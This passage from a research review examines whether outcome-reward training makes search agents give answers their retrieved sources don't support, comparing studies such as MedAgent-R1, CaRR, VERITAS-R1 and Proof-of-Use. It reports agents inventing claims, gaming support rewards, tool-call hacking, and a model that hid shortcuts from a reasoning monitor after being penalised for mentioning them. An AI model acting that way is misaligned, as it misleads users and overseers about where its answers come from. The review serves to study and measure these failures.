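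*Lost in the Maze* avoids this problem by ignoring citations. It tests the explanations that agents give with their BrowseComp answers, and these explanations are shorter than research reports. OpenAI's o3 breaks each explanation into at most ten basic claims and looks for support for them in everything the agent's tools returned. The hallucination rate is the average share of claims for which o3 finds no support.

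In the ten-claim example, suppose the agent had also opened pages that state claims 9 and 10. Citation recall would still be 70%, because the report doesn't cite those pages, but nine of the ten claims would have support in the retrieved documents. Conversely, if an agent cites a web address from memory without opening the page, the claim may pass a check against the cited page but fail a check against what the tools returned. Checking against everything the tools returned is better for finding out whether the agent invented something, while checking against the cited pages is better for finding out whether a reader can verify the claim.

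The test in *Lost in the Maze* counts a claim as supported only if a single tool result supports all of it, so claim 6 would fail unless o3 split it into its two halves.

The study compares four frameworks, meaning the prompts, tools and software around a model. Its own framework, SLIM, lets the agent choose which search results to open and periodically summarizes the agent's trajectory.

| Framework | Correct answers | Declined to answer | Unsupported claims, in wrong answers only |
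|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.0% | 1.0% | 56.7% |
| Search-o1 | 48.3% | 4.3% | 46.8% |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 20.0% | 32.3% | 96.2% |
| SLIM | 56.0% | 27.7% | 19.0% |

The last column leaves out correct answers and refusals, so it can't show how often correct answers lack support. It probably also overstates the rate for answers in general. A wrong candidate rarely fits every clue in a BrowseComp question, so an agent that claims a full match must usually have made something up. In one printed example, the correct answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent named a Filipina singer and said she satisfied every clue, including a promotion from coordinator to manager.

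The rates also cover different numbers of answers. If every refusal counts as incorrect, SLIM's 19.0% is based on about 49 of the 300 questions and ReAct's 56.7% on about 276. When ReAct filled its context window, as it often did, the software asked the model to answer without tools. Many of ReAct's unsupported claims may therefore have come from the model's memory.

### What these studies show about outcome training

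None of the three studies gives a support rate for an agent known to have learned from outcome rewards.

- Onweller and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to search and cite. They don't describe how the developers trained those models.
- Hirsch and colleagues tested systems that assign roles to existing models through prompts. AI-Q's orchestrator is GPT-5.2 and its researchers use Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 30B, MS-Agent uses three sizes of GPT-5, and TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b throughout. They don't describe the training of these models either.
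- *Lost in the Maze* includes Tongyi DeepResearch, which it identifies as trained by reinforcement learning, but reports only its accuracy and costs. The accuracies printed beside the hallucination rates match the runs with o3, which the researchers prompted and didn't train.

Some of these developers may well have used reinforcement learning, possibly with rewards for more than a correct final answer, so we can't attribute the unsupported claims to outcome rewards. The same is true of most of the agents tested on BrowseComp. In the last table, the rate for the same model ranged from 19.0% to 96.2% depending on the framework, so a difference between two finished products with different prompts and tools is poor evidence about their training.

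Exact match can't score a long report, because there is no single correct wording. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in such cases commonly have a judge model score the output against a list of criteria and use the result as the reward. Citation quality can be one of the criteria, and the judge's mistakes about it then affect the reward used to train the agent.

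### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Leung and colleagues tested eight judge models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. The judges' agreement with these labels on whether the page supports the claim ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the intervals for the judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, all overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, whose kappa was 0.59. The labels may have favored Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, which helped propose them.

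Agreement on relevance was lower, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.64. The models that proposed the labels disagreed most often about pages that were on topic but factually wrong. The gap between relevance and support in the 14-model comparison therefore depends partly on how its judge treated such pages.

The tracing method had a similar level of agreement. Hirsch and colleagues compared its labels with those of human annotators on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Choosing from six labels, the method matched the human label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.71. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 76% is roughly 63% to 86%.

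Small verifiers need little enough compute to run on every claim. Chaganti ran two of them on the same 9,226 claims. They found support for almost the same share, 51.2% and 52.1%, but gave different verdicts on a quarter of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50. The share also depends on the cutoff. In one condition, lowering the required probability of support from 0.7 to 0.3 raised the share of supported claims from 28% to 49%. He didn't check either verifier against human labels.

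Larger models aren't always better at this task. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Jev, a verifier that doesn't generate text, with the frontier model Astra on 495 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over the datasets, Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8% or 74.1%, depending on its reasoning setting. Astra was 20 points better on one set of news summaries and 14 points worse on a set of expert questions, though each set had only 45 claims. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that Jev and Astra made different errors, and that an overall accuracy figure can hide how many unsupported claims a checker catches.

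Unsupported claims are especially hard to catch when they are rare. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three verifiers on 300 citations. Two of them, AttrScore and GPT-4o, agreed on 92.3%. The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations as unsupported and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only 5 in common, so the two would give someone looking for bad citations mostly different lists.

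Agreement between checkers and human reviewers also varies within law. In *GANDR* (2026), a checker that gave legal claims one of four verdicts matched two law-trained annotators 45.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.275. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but gave it different verdicts. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its checker and an expert on citations in Chinese legal reports. The two studies use different labels and languages, so high agreement in one doesn't validate the checker in the other.

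Human labels aren't fully reliable either. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement among experts who checked claims in AI-written news answers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39. The AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts accepted. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from research reports in their own fields, and correctly labeled 60.8% of the test claims of known status hidden among them.

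## Retraining agents with a reward for support

Retraining experiments give better evidence about outcome rewards than comparisons of finished systems do. Researchers train the same model twice, once with only the outcome reward and once with an added reward for support, then compare the two agents.

If adding a reward for support raises support, the model was capable of better-supported answers than it gave when trained on the outcome reward alone. This doesn't show that outcome training lowered support, because the model may have been no better before, as seemed to be the case in the human audits of Search-R1. To find out whether it did, researchers also need to score the model just before reinforcement learning starts. Of the four experiments below, MedAgent-R1 and CaRR include that score, while VERITAS-R1 and Proof-of-Use don't.

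### VERITAS-R1

*Beyond Correctness*, which scored the reasoning steps of Search-R1, also reports a retraining experiment from October 2025. Zhou and colleagues kept Search-R1's training algorithm, retriever and copy of Wikipedia, started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and changed the reward:

reward = 1.0 × exact match + 0.05 × Information-Think + 0.02 × Think-Answer

The researchers computed the Information-Think score with the smaller model they had trained to imitate Claude's labels, and the Think-Answer score by substring matching. They left out Think-Search because the agents already scored well on it. A correct answer counts for 20 times as much as faithful reasoning. During the first pass through the training data, the agent earned only the exact-match reward. Over the next half pass, the researchers gradually raised the other weights to their full values.

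The version with the highest averages used only the first two terms:

| Question set | Information-Think, Search-R1 | Information-Think, VERITAS-R1 | Exact match, Search-R1 | Exact match, VERITAS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.762 | 0.933 | 0.482 | 0.486 |
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.821 | 0.641 | 0.650 |
| PopQA | 0.695 | 0.819 | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| HotpotQA | 0.614 | 0.718 | 0.437 | 0.445 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.423 |
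| MuSiQue | 0.442 | 0.490 | 0.201 | 0.206 |
| Bamboogle | 0.651 | 0.744 | 0.425 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.608 | 0.697 | 0.431 | 0.447 |

With all three terms, the averages are almost the same, at 0.693 and 0.445. Rewarding Think-Answer directly made little difference to that score, which rose from 0.808 to 0.869 in the version without that reward and to 0.870 in the version with all three terms.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning makes answers more accurate, but the results on individual datasets don't fit that explanation. On NQ, Information-Think rose by 0.171 and exact match by only 0.004. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Information-Think barely moved, yet exact match rose by 0.042, its largest gain. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward reached nearly the same accuracy on that dataset, 0.413, with an Information-Think score of only 0.190. Something other than better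 use of the passages must have raised accuracy there, at least if Information-Think is the measure of that use.

The gain in accuracy is probably real, though small. Three further training runs averaged 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. There is only one Search-R1 run to compare them with, so we don't know how much the baseline would vary from run to run.

The flat result on 2WikiMultiHopQA depends on delaying the faithfulness reward. When the researchers applied the reward from the start, Information-Think rose to 0.595 there and to an average of 0.766 over all seven sets. Average exact match was 0.433, compared with 0.447 for the delayed version. The researchers interpret this as the agent gaming the reward, and their training curves do show it exploring less. But an agent that really had become more faithful and somewhat less accurate would produce the same averages. Search-R1's average exact match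 was 0.431, so by these numbers the early reward made the agent much more faithful than Search-R1 without making it less accurate.

It's hard to know whether to believe those faithfulness numbers, because the same model supplied the reward during training and scored VERITAS-R1 afterward. Its judgments had matched a human annotator's on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from Search-R1. Training on a score pushes an agent toward whatever raises that score, including outputs the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

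Suppose, for instance, that the scorer wrongly passes any reasoning that opens with "Based on the search results". If Search-R1 seldom writes this, the mistake hardly affects its score. But an agent rewarded for it will write it more often, and its score will rise even if it reads the passages no better. Scoring the new agent with the same scorer then repeats the mistake. Such a mistake is plausible because the scorer learned from labels that only indicate whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, and an agent can appear to consider a passage just by mentioning it.

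Zhou and colleagues defend their method by noting that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged the agents in their first set of results, didn't label the scorer's training data. But those results cover Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, not VERITAS-R1. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a few hundred VERITAS-R1 trajectories would have been a much better test.

### MedAgent-R1

The most direct test of outcome training comes from medicine. For *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer exam-style medical questions, most of them multiple choice. The agent searches clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary, where it must cite a numbered search result for each claim, and gives its answer.

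Training began with a supervised stage. The model imitated 38,000 trajectories from larger models, which the researchers had filtered to keep those with correct answers and, on average, well-supported claims. They then continued from this model with GRPO in two ways. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. The other earned this reward:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × (searches / 8)

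Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gate is 1 only if every claim cites a search result that supports it with a probability above 0.7, according to an entailment model. Faithfulness is the average of these probabilities if all the claims pass, and −0.5 if any fail. Relevance is the share of searches that returned something close to the query. The relevance term discourages the agent from piling up search results until one happens to support each claim.

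The table compares the two rewards for three invented attempts, each with two relevant searches and three claims. When all three claims pass, the average probability of support is 0.88.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all claims supported | 1 | 1.62 |
| Correct answer, one claim unsupported | 1 | −0.08 |
| Wrong answer, all claims supported | 0 | 0.62 |

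A single unsupported claim cancels all the credit for a correct answer, and the attempt receives a lower reward than a wrong answer with good evidence. This rule is much harsher than VERITAS-R1's, under which unfaithful reasoning reduces the reward very little.

The researchers ran the experiment at two model sizes. The column for unsupported claims shows the share of claims in the evidence summary that have no citation or cite nothing that supports them. The last column shows the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the agent's claims and those that physicians thought a good summary should contain.

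| Size | Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Overlap with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised stage only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| 7B | Then outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| 7B | Then gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| 14B | Supervised stage only | 73.5% | 15.2% | 66.8 |
| 14B | Then outcome reward | 77.8% | 30.5% | 59.5 |
| 14B | Then gated reward | 78.4% | 4.3% | 85.1 |

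Outcome training therefore made answers less faithful than they were before reinforcement learning, at both model sizes, while accuracy rose by four to five points. The gated reward reversed this loss of faithfulness without reducing accuracy. Outcome training also left the agent less faithful than the original 7-billion-parameter model, which had an unsupported rate of 17.7% when given search results in its prompt. The decline was therefore more than the loss of unusually high faithfulness from the supervised stage.

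One case concerns a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had survived a heart attack. Both agents correctly recommended metformin with a second drug, empagliflozin. The outcome-trained agent retrieved one guideline, which supports the first claim in its summary. It then added, without a citation, that drugs of this type had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in deaths from cardiovascular causes. The gated agent searched for the trial, found both figures and reported the right one. A doctor who relied on the outcome-trained agent's summary would have overestimated the reduction in major cardiovascular events nearly threefold.

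Chen and colleagues call the share of unsupported claims a fabrication rate, but that name is too strong because it includes claims that a retrieved document supports but the agent didn't cite. Across all the models in the study, between 72% and 98% of claims had a citation. If the outcome-trained agent was at the bottom of that range, missing citations would account for 28 percentage points of its 31.8% fabrication rate. The outcome reward gives no credit for citing, so training may have made the agent cite less often. But missing citations can't explain the lower overlap with the physicians' claims, because that measure compares only the content.

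The result also seems to conflict with the human audits of Search-R1, which found no sign that outcome training had reduced support, but the two measured different things. The audits examined short answers, and on NQ an agent can often earn its reward by copying the answer from a passage. MedAgent-R1's outcome reward depends on the choice of answer, while its support score covers a summary that does not affect that reward. Outcome training could well preserve support for an answer while reducing support for the explanation around it. A model also has more chances to answer medical exam questions correctly from memory or by guessing among a few options.

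With the gate removed from the reward but the separate faithfulness term kept, the 7-billion-parameter agent had an unsupported rate of 12.8%. With both removed, the rate was 28.5%, so the terms for relevance and search count, which were still in place, did little for support by themselves. Accuracy stayed within half a point in both cases.

### CaRR

CaRR, short for citation-aware rubric rewards, dates from January 2026 and is meant for BrowseComp-style questions, which have many clues. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, compute its support score as follows:

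1. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop statements, with placeholders for the hidden entities. The Corvell Observatory question would become "X is the architect of the Corvell Observatory" and "Y is the birthplace of X".
2. After an attempt, a judge model checks which of these entities the agent's final response names. It disregards any statement with an unnamed entity.
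3. The judge checks whether the pages cited in the response support each remaining statement, with the agent's names filled in.
4. A program keeps only the supported statements that connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The score is the share of statements left at the end. Trajectory A in the Corvell example would score 1 if it cited its two passages. Trajectory C would score 0, even though a passage names Marrow as the architect. No passage supports the statement that Marrow was born in Ghent, so nothing connects the supported statement to the answer. Trajectory B would also score 0, because the agent took both facts from memory.

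The score adds to the reward only if the answer is correct:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (score / best score in the group)

In the earlier training group, trajectories A, B and C were correct, while D and the fifth attempt weren't. CaRR gives the five attempts rewards of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0, in that order. The advantage is about +1.14 for A and +0.48 for B and C, compared with +0.73 for all three under the outcome reward. Training still reinforces C's invented attribution, though less than half as strongly as A's reading. MedAgent-R1's gate would cancel the accuracy credit for B and C.

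After a supervised stage on 832 trajectories, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and compared CaRR with GRPO using outcome rewards alone. For the 30-billion-parameter agents, they counted statements on BrowseComp questions that all the agents had solved, which contain 10.1 statements on average.

| Training | Pages cited | All entities named | Supported by cited pages | Connected to the answer |
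|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then CaRR | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Here too, outcome training lowered support, from 61% of the statements to 52%. CaRR raised it to 65%. The researchers don't give the number of questions or any measure of uncertainty, so the rise from 6.2 to 6.6 statements could be due to chance. Even the agent trained with CaRR connected only about half of the statements to its answer.

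The drop after outcome training has two parts. The agent named all the entities in fewer statements, 7.5 instead of 8.0, and the cited pages supported a smaller share of those statements, 71% instead of 78%. An agent can leave a clue unexplained without making an unsupported claim about it. On one question, the outcome-trained agent had to find which body took over a scenic road in Ontario. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul but never identified the city described in the first half of the question. It still named the right road and cited a page for the transfer to the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. The agent trained with CaRR gave the same answer after 41 rounds instead of 21, and identified the city as Kingston. The outcome-trained agent didn't invent its answer, but its evidence doesn't establish that this is the road in the question.

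CaRR also improved accuracy. With a context limit of 64,000 tokens, the one used in training, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 12.2% of BrowseComp questions correctly after the supervised stage, 16.0% after outcome training and 17.9% with CaRR. With 128,000 tokens, the figures were 20.5%, 18.9% and 24.8%. Outcome training had apparently trained the agent to settle on an answer early, which raised accuracy under the smaller limit but lowered it under the larger one, where the agent had room to check more. Averaged over four benchmarks, this model scored 2.6 points higher with CaRR than with outcome training under the smaller limit, and 6.0 points higher under the larger one.

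### Proof-of-Use

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) addresses what it calls tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by calling its tools in the right format and answering correctly, although its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Trajectory B would qualify, since its search was useless and its answer came from memory.

The agent can use web search, a browser, a knowledge graph and sometimes a local document collection. Every item a tool returns has an identifier. Before reasoning about the results, the agent must state whether they were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the items it will use. The reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the attempt's format is invalid.

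The citation part of the reward gives a step +1 if the agent uses the tags correctly, cites something whenever it says "yes", and cites only identifiers that exist. Otherwise the step gets −1. The score doesn't depend on whether the cited item supports anything, so an agent could cite an irrelevant item at every step and still get +1 each time.

The sensitivity part tests whether the agent reacts to its evidence. If the agent called the results helpful, the software replaces the cited items with text on another topic and measures the probability that the agent would still say "yes". A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, and rewards a rise in the same probability.

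This reward comes closer than a score for wording to testing whether the agent depends on what it retrieves, but it tests only the agent's verdict on whether a passage is helpful. An agent could learn to recognize relevant passages, report them correctly and still answer from memory. The inserted passage need not be true, so the reward also encourages the agent to be receptive to plausible falsehoods.

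The answer part mixes two scores:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

A judge model scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer. The weight α shrinks as the agent becomes more accurate:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(κ(c − τ)))

Here c is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. With made-up settings of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.95 when the agent gets 20% right and 0.12 when it gets 70% right. The agent first learns to give supported answers and later earns most of this part of the reward by being correct. VERITAS-R1 instead rewarded accuracy first and faithfulness later. Each group reports that its schedule worked better than the alternative it tried.

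For comparison, Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher, an existing agent, with the same tools and its usual rewards for format and correct answers. A judge model marked 61.7% of its answers correct on HotpotQA, 67.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 58.7% on NQ. Proof-of-Use reached 67.2%, 78.0% and 67.2%. We can't credit the reward with the whole difference, because Proof-of-Use also began with supervised training on trajectories from GPT-5, which DeepResearcher apparently didn't have. Supervised training alone wasn't enough, since the agent scored only 45.5% on HotpotQA before reinforcement learning.

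The main evidence offered for tool-call hacking is that the retrained DeepResearcher narrowed its choice of tools, making 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser. This is suspicious because an agent that rarely opens a page has to rely on short extracts. But an agent could use one tool all the time and read every result carefully, or divide its calls evenly among four tools and ignore what they return. Web search may also be the best tool for these questions. A narrow choice of tools is therefore only indirect evidence that answers lack support.

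The study doesn't report how often either agent's answers were supported. It gives one example, in which the researchers replaced a tool's entire response with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and chose to try another tool. Ma and colleagues say they saw this contrast consistently, but they give no counts. The test also closely resembles the sensitivity exercise in Proof-of-Use's training, so we expect that agent to pass it.

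### Whether the rewards teach only the appearance of support

A reward for support usually depends on a model that reads the agent's text, so the agent may learn to write text that passes this check without changing how it reaches its answers.

Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run where something similar happened. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this didn't mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

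Support rewards could have the same effect on the use of memory. In trajectory B, the agent states that it remembers where Marrow was born. MedAgent-R1's gate would cancel its accuracy credit for that claim because the claim has no citation. The agent could respond by searching for a page that confirms the birthplace, which is what the designers want. It could also leave the claim out of its summary and still rely on memory, or attach a citation that the entailment model wrongly accepts. In both cases, the reward would improve, but the reader would know less about where the answer came from. SOAR's reward gives the agent less incentive to hide its use of memory, because the agent can declare memory as its source.

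Google's result is only partly comparable, because a support scorer is given the retrieved documents as well as the agent's text and so can catch many false attributions. These raise the agent's reward only where the scorer makes mistakes or doesn't check. The scorer's accuracy on the retrained agent's answers therefore matters more than its accuracy on the original agent's.

The agent might also post-rationalize, by deciding on "Ghent" from memory and then citing a page that states it. This is less troubling, because a reader can still check the answer. It is a failure only if one wants agents to rely on what they retrieve, rather than just give verifiable answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce only verifiability. Search-G1's reward is meant to encourage reliance instead, and human annotators found fewer unsupported answers from Search-G1 than from Search-R1.

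The experiments contain some evidence of gaming. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check that supported statements were connected to the answer, the 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. They report that the agent had learned to find entities that fit single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. On the Corvell question, for example, such an agent might cite a page about another person born in Ghent. They also count no more than 20 cited pages per response, so that an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it has seen.

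Chen and colleagues checked whether the gated agent was gaming the reward through the wording of its evidence summaries. Vague claims are easier to support, but the gated agent used 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, slightly more than the outcome-trained agent's 2.1. It also stayed closer to the wording of its sources, with an overlap of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26. Some of that difference is to be expected from an agent that uses its sources more. When the researchers raised the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1.0, the overlap with the physicians' claims rose further, from 82.6 to 86.2, but the agent began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point.

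### Which results have an independent check

If a reward teaches only the appearance of support, a measure that played no part in training should show a smaller improvement or none. Accuracy, which all four studies report, can't serve as this measure. Only MedAgent-R1 has an independent check on support:

| Experiment | What scored support during training | What scored support afterwards | Independent? |
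|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS-R1 | Imitation of Claude; substring match | The same scorers | No |
| MedAgent-R1 | Entailment model | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, physicians, replaced search results | Yes |
| CaRR | DeepSeek-V3.2, following the steps above | The same steps | No |
| Proof-of-Use | GPT-4o-mini; reaction to altered evidence | One printed example | No |

For CaRR, people checked the judge on 10 trajectories and agreed with it on 95.1% of 164 statements. But those trajectories came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the check has the same weakness as VERITAS-R1's. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the trained agent's research reports as better, but on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, not on whether the citations supported the claims.

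The unsupported rates for MedAgent-R1, 31.8% and 4.7%, came from GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost the same rates, 32.5% and 5.2%. Both models apply the same criterion as the reward, so their ratings can reveal the entailment model's mistakes but not a flaw in the criterion.

Two physicians then judged 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. They found 29.9% of the outcome-trained agent's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% for the gated agent. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these percentages aren't estimates of the true rates. In a separate review, physicians who didn't know which agent had written each response rated its use of evidence on a five-point scale. The gated agent averaged 4.32 and the outcome-trained agent 2.87.

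The most informative check doesn't depend on anyone reading the summaries. Chen and colleagues replaced each agent's search results with results for an unrelated question, or with a note that the search had found nothing, and measured accuracy again:

| Training | Real results | Unrelated results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Then outcome reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
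| Then gated reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The sizes of the drops are uncertain because the first column repeats the averages from the full benchmarks, which contain several thousand questions, while the test is supposed to cover 800. The other two columns can still be compared between agents. With unrelated search results, the outcome-trained agent answered about 11 percentage points more questions correctly than the gated agent, with a rough interval of 6 to 16 points. The outcome-trained agent evidently needed its documents less, as expected if it had learned to answer from memory.

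The gated agent's lower score may reflect abstentions rather than less knowledge. It was prompted to say when the evidence was insufficient, and an answer that does this without choosing an option counts as wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report how often that happened. With no search results, the gated agent still answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, but no retrieved document supported those answers.
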